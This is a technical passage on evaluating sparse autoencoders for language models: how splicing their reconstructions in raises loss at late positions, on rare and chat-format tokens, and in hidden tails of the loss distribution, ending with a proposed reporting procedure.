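$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{p}_s) + \mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_s$$

At layer 0, the SAE then receives the same kind of sum as in training, and the language model still receives the correct position vector. If the loss increase at late positions falls to its usual level, unfamiliar position vectors caused the failure. At later layers, the test is only approximate because the model has already processed the original position vector.

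A reader of the 2024 analysis had proposed a simpler version, which runs the SAE on the token vector alone and adds the position vector by hand during the splice. The analyst considered this a valuable test but guessed that it would work badly, because the SAE might have learned directions that mix token and position. The swap avoids that problem by always giving the SAE a position vector from its training range.

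Part of the rise may come from the amount of preceding text rather than from position vectors. A token with 900 tokens before it can carry information about more people, events and earlier sentences than a token with 90. Bloom noticed informally that the number of active directions sometimes grew over the course of a text. The added context would explain a gradual rise both within and beyond the training length, but not a sudden one right after position 128.

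### Llama Scope and newer SAEs

The best comparison for the GPT-2 result is an experiment by He, Shu and colleagues (2024) in *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested two of those at the model's middle layer on texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

They used all 166 documents longer than 8,192 tokens in the long-text benchmark L-Eval and cut each to that length, so every position had one activation from each document.

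The SAEs got only slightly worse. In the last 1,024 tokens, the mean squared error was 0.0086, which He and colleagues describe as 12 per cent higher than on the training data. The number of active directions rose from 50 to 55, which was possible because they had replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. The error appeared to level off towards the end of the texts.

Some of the 12 per cent may come from the kind of text, since the SAEs trained on a general mix of web pages, books and code instead of L-Eval documents. The curve over the same 166 documents is better evidence about length than the comparison with the training data, and it also rose only moderately.

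Llama-3.1-8B uses rotary embeddings, so this result fits the one for Pythia-70m. But the training length was also eight times Bloom's and the model was far larger, so the embeddings may not explain the difference. The length could matter because position 1,025 may resemble position 1,000 more closely than position 129 resembles position 100.

He et al. plotted reconstruction error and the number of active directions by position, but not the loss increase. On ordinary text, splicing in the wider SAE at this layer raised the loss by 0.162 nats. If the loss increase grew in proportion to the squared error, a 12 per cent rise in that error would bring it to about 0.18 nats. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the extra error may lie in directions that affect later layers more or less strongly. It could also be higher because a prediction at position 8,000 depends on many more reconstructed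 activations than one at position 1,000.

Recent work doesn't necessarily test longer texts than work from 2024. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cut documents to 1,024 tokens when collecting Gemma-2-2B activations to train and validate its SAEs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* used 128-token windows. Such tests can be sound for short texts, but they don't cover activations at later positions.

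How the loss changes beyond the training length matters more for chat models, because a conversation or a long document can easily run past 1,024 tokens. Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The mild result for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B may not hold for the Gemma 3 models, the models in *Qwen-Scope* or Llama's other layers, particularly since the early layers of GPT-2 small did much worse than the late ones.

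The researcher who carried out the GPT-2 replication later suggested publishing the loss increase both at the training length and on texts of arbitrary length. For an SAE that people will use on long conversations, the second test should include conversations at least as long as those they plan to study, with separate curves for an early, a middle and a late layer.

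## Checking rare tokens and other underrepresented text

An SAE may also do badly on text that was scarce in its training data, wherever that text appears. As an invented example, suppose that 2 per cent of predictions involve rare tokens, and that the splice raises the loss by 1.0 nat on each of these and by 0.06 nats on each of the others. The average loss then rises by 0.079 nats, close to the 0.081 that Delisle and Tan measured for GPT-2 small, and rare tokens account for about a quarter of the rise.

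### Three meanings of "rare"

In the text "The zoo's axolotl sleeps", if each word is one token, "axolotl" is a rare next token at position 2 and a rare current token at position 3. At position 2, the SAE reconstructs the activation at "zoo's", which is fairly common, and the model has to predict an unusual word. At position 3, the SAE has to reconstruct an unusual activation, while the model has to predict the ordinary word "sleeps". A bad reconstruction at position 3 can damage predictions much later in the text, for instance if the animal is mentioned again.

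Counting single tokens misses some kinds of rare text. A subject or format can be rare even when its tokens are common. A physics paper, for example, may consist mostly of common tokens such as "field" and "spin" in unusual combinations. Tokenizers also split many rare words into common fragments, so a drug name could consist of three pieces that each occur in thousands of other words.

### Sorting predictions by frequency

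1. Count how often each token occurs in the SAE's training data, or in a large sample of it.
2. Group the tokens by powers of ten, such as 1 to 10 occurrences per million. Give tokens that never occur a bin of their own.
3. Label every saved prediction twice, once with the bin of its current token and once with the bin of its next token.
4. Within each bin, compare only predictions with similar original losses and similar positions.
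5. For each bin, report the number of predictions and documents, the average loss increase, and the bin's share of the total increase.

The token counts should come from the SAE's training data because a token that is rare there can be common in the evaluation text. For example, the markers between chat turns are very common in conversations, but an SAE trained on web pages may never have been trained on one. Counting pairs of tokens in the training data also finds some of the rare words made of common tokens.

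Step 4 matters because rare next tokens are often hard to predict even without a splice. *Perplexed* (2024), a study of language models for program code, found a rank correlation of about −0.32 between a token's frequency and its loss. Nine of the ten worst-predicted tokens occurred only once, but so did the best-predicted token, the word fragment "usiness". The average loss for a token that occurs once is based on a single prediction, so we should expect extremes in both directions. Each bin therefore needs many different tokens.

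Part of the difficulty may come from how language models learn. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) analyses training methods that scale each update by the size of recent gradients. When a rare token appears, these methods shrink the large correction that raises its probability. In the long gap before the token appears again, they shrink the many small downward corrections much less. According to this analysis, the model therefore gives the token too low a probability, and the bias grows as tokens get rarer.

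Comparing bins without controlling for the original loss can hide a real problem just as easily as it can make one appear where none exists. In the following invented example, the last column shows almost equal average increases in loss.

| Next token | Original loss below 2 nats | Original loss of 2 nats or more | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.10 (70% of predictions) | −0.02 (30%) | 0.064 |
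| Rare | 0.60 (10% of predictions) | 0.00 (90%) | 0.060 |

Among predictions the model originally made well, the splice does six times as much damage when the next token is rare. The last column doesn't show this because the model already predicted most rare tokens badly.

The control also has a drawback, which is that rare next tokens with a low original loss are unusual. Many are names the text has already mentioned or the ends of long words. The model often predicts them by copying from earlier positions, so the reconstruction error that raises the loss may be far from the prediction.

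A partial splice tests rare current tokens more directly. The researcher replaces activations with their reconstructions only at rare tokens, then, in a separate run, only at an equal number of common tokens in similar positions, and compares how much the loss rises on all later predictions.

### Why training favours common text

An SAE's average squared error is a weighted sum over tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 = \sum_v q_v E_v$$

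Here $q_v$ is token $v$'s share of the training activations and $E_v$ is the average squared error at that token. If one token makes up 4 per cent of the data and another occurs once per million tokens, reducing $E_v$ by 1 for the first lowers the overall average error as much as reducing it by 40,000 for the second.

The dictionary also has too few directions to give each token its own. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) trained SAEs with 12,288 directions for GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Even very large dictionaries leave out rare concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found directions for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. That earlier study estimated that an SAE might need a billion directions to capture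 a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Short token sequences make the imbalance worse. After a BOS token, the activation at position 2 depends on only one other token, so the SAE repeatedly receives the same few vectors, whereas nearly every activation at position 100 is unique. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short sequences in OpenWebText, the training text of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. They also found that an activation late in a text usually still resembles the activation of its token alone, so a direction that helps to reconstruct a common token alone also helps in many other contexts. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the directions in Bloom's SAEs reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs.

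This argument predicts larger errors at rare tokens, but such errors don't prove that the SAE's training caused them, because the language model was also trained on few examples of these tokens. *TIDE* (2026) calculates that the starting vector of a token that occurs once in the training data receives at most about a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal that a very common token's vector receives. (The exact ratio depends on an assumption about gradient sizes.) A vector that has barely moved from its random initial values could be hard for any SAE to reconstruct. The error could also be harmless if later layers never learned to use the vector.

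### A separate vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm tested the prediction on Bloom's SAEs by running single tokens through GPT-2 small after a BOS token. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the squared reconstruction error fell as the token's frequency in OpenWebText rose. The SAEs also used fewer active directions for common tokens, as expected if the SAEs had memorized those tokens. The pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because even rare pairs often consist of common tokens.

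This is the most direct evidence that frequency matters, and it uses counts from the right text. But each token contributed only one activation, always at position 2 and without context, so the error at a rare word in the middle of an article could follow a different pattern.

Their remedy is to store one extra vector for each token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_t) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{w}_{v(t)}$$

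The token at position $t$ is $v(t)$, and $\mathbf{w}_{v(t)}$ is its vector from the lookup table. The encoder stays the same. Each lookup vector is initialized to the activation its token produces when only a BOS token precedes it, and training then adjusts it. This initialization should help rare tokens in particular, because their vectors receive few updates. The SAE's directions no longer have to reconstruct the token itself and can represent what the context adds.

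In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this design matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs while using about 25 per cent fewer active directions. It also lowered the loss in Pythia-1.4B, where both kinds of SAE used 50 active directions per token. The table gives the average rise in loss as a percentage of the original loss.

| Layer | Ordinary TopK SAE | With a vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
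| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The lookup table removes 41 per cent of the increase in loss at layer 12 but only 22 per cent at layer 20. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens and consider them undertrained, though the ordinary SAEs showed no sign of catching up with those that have the table.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the lookup table supplies the token's identity from outside the activation, on top of the 50 directions. More importantly, an average can't show whether rare tokens benefited most, because common tokens have lookup vectors too and the freed directions could improve predictions everywhere.

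### SAEs for a rare subject

Muhamed and colleagues instead continued the training of an existing SAE on text about one subject. They used an SAE with 16,384 directions for Google's first Gemma 2B model. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched OpenWebText for similar passages, 13.9 million tokens in all. They compared several ways of searching:

- Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the examples.
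- Dense retrieval turns passages into vectors with a separate neural network and picks those closest to the examples.
- Influence ranking starts from the results of either search and keeps the passages whose effect on the SAE's weights is most similar to that of the examples.

They then spliced each SAE into the model and measured perplexity, normally the exponential of the average loss, on 4.8 million tokens of other physics papers. Every SAE trained on selected text gave lower perplexity than one trained further on general OpenWebText. At L0 values from 60 to 140, influence ranking gave the lowest perplexity, closely followed by dense retrieval and then keyword search.

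Keyword search did much worse on physics questions and answers, which have a different format from papers. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens also helped on papers but hurt on questions. These SAEs had evidently learned the style of physics papers as well as the subject, so a test of a rare subject should include more than one format. For toxic text, dense retrieval again did better than keyword search.

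These losses were measured with the reconstructions spliced into the model and averaged over three training runs, but they test text on a rare subject rather than rare tokens. Most tokens in a physics paper are ordinary words, so the improvement could come mainly from those.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried tilted risk minimization, a training loss that gives the worst examples more weight. For $N$ activations with losses $L_i$ and a tilt $\tau$, it is

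$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\tau L_i}\right)$$

Suppose three activations have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, 2.0. With $\tau = 1$ it gives 3.67, and the fourth activation has 95 per cent of the influence on the next training step. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, and training with tilts that large amounts to reducing the largest loss in each batch.

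In a language model with a million parameters, a tilted SAE had smaller and less variable reconstruction errors at rare tokens than an ordinary SAE, but a slightly higher average error. When spliced into Gemma on physics papers, tilted SAEs matched the perplexity of SAEs trained the ordinary way on the same selected text only at L0 values from 85 to 100. They did worse outside that range, and nobody measured whether the loss fell at rare tokens.

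Tilting could also favour the wrong activations, because the largest errors don't always come from rare concepts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, they are much more common at massive activations, so training a tilted SAE might mainly reduce errors there.

One result from the same study shows how much an average can understate a benefit to a small group. The task was to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The researchers further trained general SAEs on 8 million tokens that dense retrieval had picked from a large general text collection, using five biographies as examples. Average accuracy rose from 88.5 to 90.2 per cent, while accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent. When the researchers also retrained the classifier, the advantage of the further SAE training for that group shrank to half a percentage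 point.

### Whether larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

If rare tokens do badly because the dictionary has too few directions, a larger dictionary might solve the problem. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. They used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 positions of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. For each pair of SAEs, they multiplied the smaller one's squared error at every token by a single constant $c$ and tested how well this predicted the larger one's error:

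$$\lVert\mathbf{e}_{\text{large}}\rVert^2 \approx c\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_{\text{small}}\rVert^2$$

The predictions were accurate, though less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, but a larger SAE can still have lower error. If $c$ were 0.5 and the fit perfect, the larger SAE would halve the error on every token, and the same tokens would still have the largest errors. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to find the tokens that a much larger one will probably reconstruct badly.

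Tokens whose activations are hard to reconstruct aren't necessarily rare. Engels and colleagues found that in the first few layers, a token's identity predicted the size of the reconstruction error better than a linear function of the whole activation did. In later layers it predicted the error much worse. A token's frequency is fixed by its identity, so frequency shouldn't explain more of the variation than identity does. Beyond the early layers, frequency bins will therefore miss much of what makes an activation hard to reconstruct, because that depends on the context.

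### Chat-format tokens

Conversations given to chat models contain special tokens that mark, for instance, where each turn begins. *Breaking the Block* compares SAEs trained for these models on blocks of general text from the Pile dataset, on blocks of conversations joined end to end, and on separate conversations. The table gives results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20. The error ratio, calculated from the published logarithms, is the squared error at special tokens divided by that at all tokens.

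| Model | SAE training text | Error ratio | KL divergence for special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General text | 45 | 0.0029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Joined conversations | 20 | 0.0010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Separate conversations | 5 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General text | 18 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Joined conversations | 4 | 0.00003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Separate conversations | 0.7 | 0.0015 |

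SAEs trained on general text reconstruct special tokens very badly, as expected if their training data contained few or none. Training on joined conversations, which do contain these tokens, solves only part of the problem. *Breaking the Block* attributes the remaining error to attention between unrelated conversations in the same block. Limiting separate conversations to 2,048 tokens, the block length, hardly changed the results for Llama, so sequence length isn't the reason.

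The error on special tokens may also come from the first position. Conversations in these formats start with a special token, so the error from a massive activation there counts towards the special-token error. An SAE trained on separate conversations receives a first-position activation once per conversation, while one trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens receives them much less often. The published tables combine all special tokens, so they can't separate errors caused by the format from those caused by the first position.

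Reconstruction error isn't enough to judge an SAE, because KL divergence can get worse as the error falls. For Llama, both measures improve. For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAE trained on separate conversations has about 260 times less squared error at special tokens than the one trained on general text, but its KL divergence there is more than four times as high.

The KL divergence was higher for special tokens than overall in nine of the twelve SAEs trained on general text. The gap was largest in Qwen2.5-3B, where the special-token divergence was about 27 times the overall one. Splicing reconstructions into that model raised the average loss by 51 per cent, but the overall divergence was only 0.006. That is far too small to be in nats per prediction, so the values are useful only for comparison with each other. It also isn't clear whether the special-token figure covers predictions made at those tokens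 or the probabilities of the tokens themselves.

### Reconstruction error and spliced loss

On average, the size of an error is a reasonable guide to how much it raises the loss. Engels and colleagues divided SAE errors into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder, then restored one part at a time during the splice. Each part contributed to the loss roughly in proportion to its size. But they compared parts of the error, not tokens.

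The kind of reconstruction error also appears to matter. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added KL divergence to the usual squared-error objective for the last 25 million training tokens, and the rise in loss from splicing in the reconstructions shrank by 20 to 50 per cent. Rare tokens may benefit less, because the new objective is still an average that common text dominates.

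The studies differ in what they measured:

| Study | Reconstruction error | Effect of the splice |
|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Wilhelm | By token frequency | Average loss |
| Muhamed and colleagues | By token frequency, in a very small model | Average perplexity on physics and toxic text |
| Engels and colleagues | At each token, for SAEs of different sizes | Average loss for each part of the error |
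| *Breaking the Block* | For special tokens and all tokens | Average loss, and KL divergence for special tokens |

None of these studies breaks down the loss with spliced-in reconstructions by token frequency, and no other published study seems to. The claim that rare tokens account for much of the increase in loss is therefore plausible but untested.

Tokenized SAEs, which add a lookup table to an ordinary SAE, would make a good test. A researcher could splice each kind of SAE into the model, run it on the same texts, and compare the loss increases in each frequency bin. If the lookup table helps mainly when the current token is rare, the ordinary SAE's poor reconstructions of rare tokens were probably raising the loss. If it helps equally in every bin, the gain more likely comes from the directions it frees for representing context.

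## Finding damage that an average conceals and reporting it

Suppose SAE A raises the loss by 0.08 nats on every prediction, while SAE B raises it by 4 nats on 2 per cent of predictions and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have a splice cost of 0.08 nats. If the original loss is 3.0 nats and zeroing the activations raises it to 10.0, both also recover the same fraction of the loss:

$$1 - \frac{3.08 - 3.0}{10.0 - 3.0} = 98.9\%$$

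In this example with invented numbers, SAE A lowers the probability of each correct token by about 8 per cent, while SAE B lowers it by a factor of 55 at one prediction in fifty. If these large drops are spread at random, a passage of 100 predictions has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one.

### Which breakdowns tell the two apart

| Statistic | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss increase (nats) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
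| Median (nats) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 95th percentile (nats) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 99th percentile (nats) | 0.08 | 4 |
| Predictions that got worse by more than 1 nat | 0% | 2% |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% of increases | 1% | 50% |

The median and the 95th percentile differ between the two SAEs, but both make SAE B look perfect, because its failures show up only in statistics about the top few per cent.

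Tables by position or token frequency help only if the failures cluster. If SAE B fails at random places, about 2 per cent of the predictions in every bin are bad, and every bin averages roughly 0.08 nats, just as for SAE A. If it fails only on the first prediction of 51-token sequences, the position table shows 4 nats at position 1 and zero everywhere else. If it fails only after rare tokens, the position table may look flat while the frequency table shows the problem. A researcher therefore needs the upper quantiles to detect a bad tail and the tables to locate it.

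The failures could also be concentrated in a few documents. Suppose SAE B fails on every prediction in two of 100 equally long documents and nowhere else. Resampling whole documents then gives an interval of roughly 0 to 0.20 nats for the average rise in loss, while the interval for SAE A has zero width. A surprisingly wide interval is a reason to check the average for each document.

### How variance explained hides errors outside PC1

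Average reconstruction scores have a similar problem, but they conceal which directions are damaged instead of which tokens. Delisle and Tan show this by splitting the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) between the first principal component (PC1) and all other directions.

Any vector is the sum of a piece along PC1 and a piece at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two pieces add up to the squared length of the whole. This holds for the reconstruction error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and for the deviation from the mean $\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. Let $V$ be the total variance and $w$ the share of it along PC1. The variance along PC1 is then $wV$, and the variance outside it is $(1-w)V$. The squared error in each part is that part's variance times its own FVU. Adding the two errors and dividing by $V$ gives

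$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. In the SAEs they trained, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total error, and the factor predicted the measured ratio to within 0.2 per cent.

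| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 per cent of the variance, which gives them by far the best ordinary FVU in the table. But they leave 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, more than any other SAEs in the table.

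The dominance factor depends on the activations and not on the SAE, so it doesn't change the ranking of SAEs at the same site if they all reconstruct PC1 well. Delisle and Tan tested four Gemma Scope SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the ratio was 1.25 for all of them. Comparisons between layers are less reliable. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is 10 per cent after the first layer, 93 per cent after the fourth and 45 per cent after the eleventh. The same FVU outside PC1 would therefore give an overall FVU about 12 times lower after the fourth layer than after the first.

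Text length also affects FVU, because longer texts contain proportionally fewer first positions. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, FVU rose fivefold, from 0.024 on 128-token texts to 0.119 on 2,049-token texts made by joining documents. Its FVU outside PC1 fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

The FVU outside PC1 corrects this distortion, but it still measures only reconstruction. It was a better guide to the spliced loss than the ordinary FVU for the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs trained on whitened activations, but it was misleading for GPT-2. The whitened GPT-2 SAEs had less error outside PC1 than the standard ones (0.134 against 0.137) but a higher spliced loss (4.136 nats against 4.114). Lieberum and colleagues found a similar mismatch across sites in Gemma 2, where the FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but splicing into the residual stream consistently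 raised the loss most.

### What happens when extreme activations are removed

Delisle and Tan also calculated both scores for 50 SAEs from five public collections. The gap was largest for the Qwen-Scope SAEs, which the Qwen Team had trained without activations of extreme norm. The table gives the results for the SAEs with 50 active directions per token, first on all activations and then without the roughly 0.8 per cent whose norm was more than ten times the median.

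| Layer | FVU, all | FVU outside PC1, all | Ratio | FVU, filtered | FVU outside PC1, filtered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 175 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 20.8 | 92 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.09 |

With 100 active directions, the unfiltered ratio was 220 at layer 7 and 105 at layer 18. At these two layers, the scores differed by a factor of 92 to 220 on all activations but by only about 1.03 on the filtered ones.

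At layer 7, the unfiltered FVU is above 1, so always predicting the mean would have given a smaller error. The dominance factor is about 345, but the measured ratio is 175 because roughly half the squared error lies along PC1. This SAE evidently hadn't learned to reconstruct PC1, which the approximation requires.

Filtering out the outliers, which make up 0.8 per cent of activations, can raise or lower the ordinary FVU. It fell from 1.02 to 0.24 at layer 7 and rose from 0.23 to 0.33 at layer 18, although the SAEs and their reconstructions of the remaining activations had not changed. At layer 18, the outliers supplied almost all the variance, and the SAE reconstructed them just well enough to lower the overall FVU.

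These are all reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan didn't report spliced losses for the released SAEs, so it isn't known how much the large errors at layers 7 and 18 would harm Qwen3-8B's predictions.

Most of the other released SAEs had much smaller gaps. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the GPT-2 SAEs of Gao and colleagues, though it reached 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. The GPT-2 result depends on where one measures the error. For one of those SAEs, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations it receives but 10.9 on the model's original activations.

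### A precise average can still conceal failures

Benchmark noise is a separate problem, and it affects loss metrics less than most other metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench on four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, chosen to differ in design and sparsity, and scored each SAE at many points during training. Chanin calculated the signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the random variation between successive scores of one SAE.

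| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared error and variance explained | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 |
| Best metric outside this group | 6.6 |

In a harder test, Chanin compared four variants of a single design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants too large to attribute to chance, including the four reconstruction and loss metrics.

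This is good evidence that average loss can rank SAEs consistently, but every metric in the test was an average over an evaluation set. Average loss would give SAEs A and B the same score even if it were measured without noise. Chanin also repeated most of the other metrics on one fixed SAE with different random seeds, but not the loss measurements, so researchers still have to estimate the uncertainty from their choice of text.

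Chanin gives a rule for comparing two single scores that would also work for splice costs. It uses the standard deviation $s$ of five scores for one SAE, each from a different sample of text. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, and with only five repeats the 95 per cent threshold is 2.78 times that, or about $3.93\,s$. If $s$ were 0.002 nats, two splice costs would have to differ by about 0.008 nats to justify calling one SAE better. Running both SAEs on the same documents usually makes smaller differences detectable.

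### The limits of breakdowns

The more bins a researcher checks, the more likely it is that one of them looks bad by chance. Suppose the researcher checks 20 independent bins and flags every bin whose average differs from the overall average at the 5 per cent significance level. Even if the SAE raises the loss equally in every bin, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. A table of ten position bins by ten frequency bins would produce about five false flags. Choosing the bins in advance helps, as does looking for patterns in half of the documents and testing them on the other half.

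Small bins are also noisy, especially when the damage is concentrated. If SAE B's failures are scattered at random, 13 per cent of bins with 100 predictions contain no failures and show no damage, while 5 per cent contain five or more and average at least 0.20 nats. Reducing a bin's standard error to 0.01 nats would take more than 3,000 predictions, each from a different document.

A large increase in loss on one token may not matter. Suppose the splice lowers the probability of "however" from 0.30 to 0.005 because the model now gives "but" a higher probability. The loss rises by 4.1 nats, yet the sentence would mean nearly the same. A much smaller increase can be more serious. If the probability of "not" in "The drug is not safe" falls from 0.55 to 0.40 and "safe" becomes the most likely next word, the loss rises by only 0.32 nats, but the model's most likely statement is now the opposite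 of the original. Researchers can use per-token losses to find the right passages, but they have to test the model on a particular task to learn whether the damage matters there.

### When the plain average is enough

If only the total probability of long texts matters, the average is the right measure. SAEs A and B both lower a text's log-probability by about 800 nats over 10,000 predictions, so someone using the model to compress text would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

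The average is also enough to check whether a single SAE is still improving during training, as long as the text and the exclusion rules stay the same.

Finally, a very small average limits how many predictions can have large loss increases. Let $m$ be the average loss increase with every decrease counted as zero. By Markov's inequality, the share of predictions whose loss rises by at least $a$ nats can't be more than $m/a$, since those predictions alone would otherwise push the average above $m$. With $m = 0.08$ and $a = 4$, the limit is 2 per cent, and SAE B reaches it. With $m = 0.002$, the limit is 0.05 per cent, and many researchers could reasonably stop looking for hidden damage there. The ordinary splice cost doesn't give this guarantee, because improvements on some predictions can offset failures on others.

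A high average loss is less conclusive than a low one. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs that failed badly on long texts worked well within their 128-token training length.

### A reporting procedure

1. **Lengths.** State the SAE's training length and evaluate on texts at least as long as those it will be used on. One run on long texts gives the average both within the training length and beyond it.
2. **Exclusions.** List separately which tokens were left out of SAE training, the splice and the scoring, and what share of the text they make up.
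3. **Mean.** Give the original loss and the splice cost, with a 95 per cent interval from resampling documents. Add the average with decreases counted as zero.
4. **Upper quantiles.** Give the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the maximum, and the share of the total that comes from the largest 1 per cent of increases.
5. **Position and frequency.** For each bin, give the number of predictions, the original loss and the loss increase with its interval.
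6. **First position left unspliced.** Run the splice again with the original activation at position 1 and leave the prediction there unscored. If the model has massive activations elsewhere, do the same for those positions.
7. **The 50 worst predictions.** Read them with the text that precedes them, next to 50 randomly chosen predictions with similar original losses. Without this comparison, it is easy to mistake something common in all text for a cause of the damage. Count the documents too, because 50 failures in three documents may have only three causes.

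Anyone who also reports the FVU should add PC1's share of the variance and the FVU outside PC1.

The following report is for an invented SAE, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluation text | 500 documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens including BOS |
| SAE training length | 1,024 tokens |
| Left out of SAE training | BOS |
| Left out of the splice and the scoring | Nothing |
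| Original loss | 2.75 nats |
| Splice cost | 0.091 nats (0.084 to 0.099) |
| Average with decreases counted as zero | 0.106 nats |
| 99th percentile, 99.9th percentile, maximum | 1.6, 5.2 and 14.1 nats |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% | 30% |
| Splice cost without the first prediction | 0.090 nats |
| The same, with the original BOS activation kept | 0.085 nats |
| 50 worst predictions, from 31 documents | 24 repeat a name or number from over 1,000 tokens earlier, 15 follow a rare token, 11 show no pattern |

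The breakdown sorts the same predictions twice, by position and by how often the current token occurs in the SAE's training data.

| Group | Predictions | Original loss | Loss increase (nats) | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (BOS) | 500 | 7.5 | 3.00 (2.90 to 3.10) | 2% |
| Positions 2 to 1,024 | 511,500 | 2.9 | 0.070 (0.065 to 0.076) | 38% |
| Positions 1,025 to 2,047 | 511,500 | 2.6 | 0.110 (0.099 to 0.122) | 60% |
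| Over 1,000 per million | 613,800 | 2.7 | 0.060 (0.055 to 0.065) | 39% |
| 10 to 1,000 per million | 368,280 | 2.8 | 0.100 (0.091 to 0.110) | 39% |
| Under 10 per million | 40,920 | 3.1 | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 20% |

Someone who wants to use this SAE on short texts can calculate that splicing it in raises the average loss by 0.073 nats over the first 1,024 positions. In longer texts, the loss rises more at later positions, and the worst predictions there often involve a name or number from much earlier. The prediction at BOS gets much worse, but it adds little to the total, and restoring the BOS activation lowers the loss on the other predictions by only 0.005 nats on average.

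Rare current tokens account for 4 per cent of predictions and 20 per cent of the increase in loss. Their original loss is only slightly higher than that of other tokens, so harder predictions probably don't explain the difference. Rare tokens could occur more often late in these documents, and if so, some of the same damage would be counted in both the position and frequency tables. Sorting tokens by position and frequency together would test this. Splicing in reconstructions only at rare tokens would show whether the reconstructions at those tokens cause the increase.
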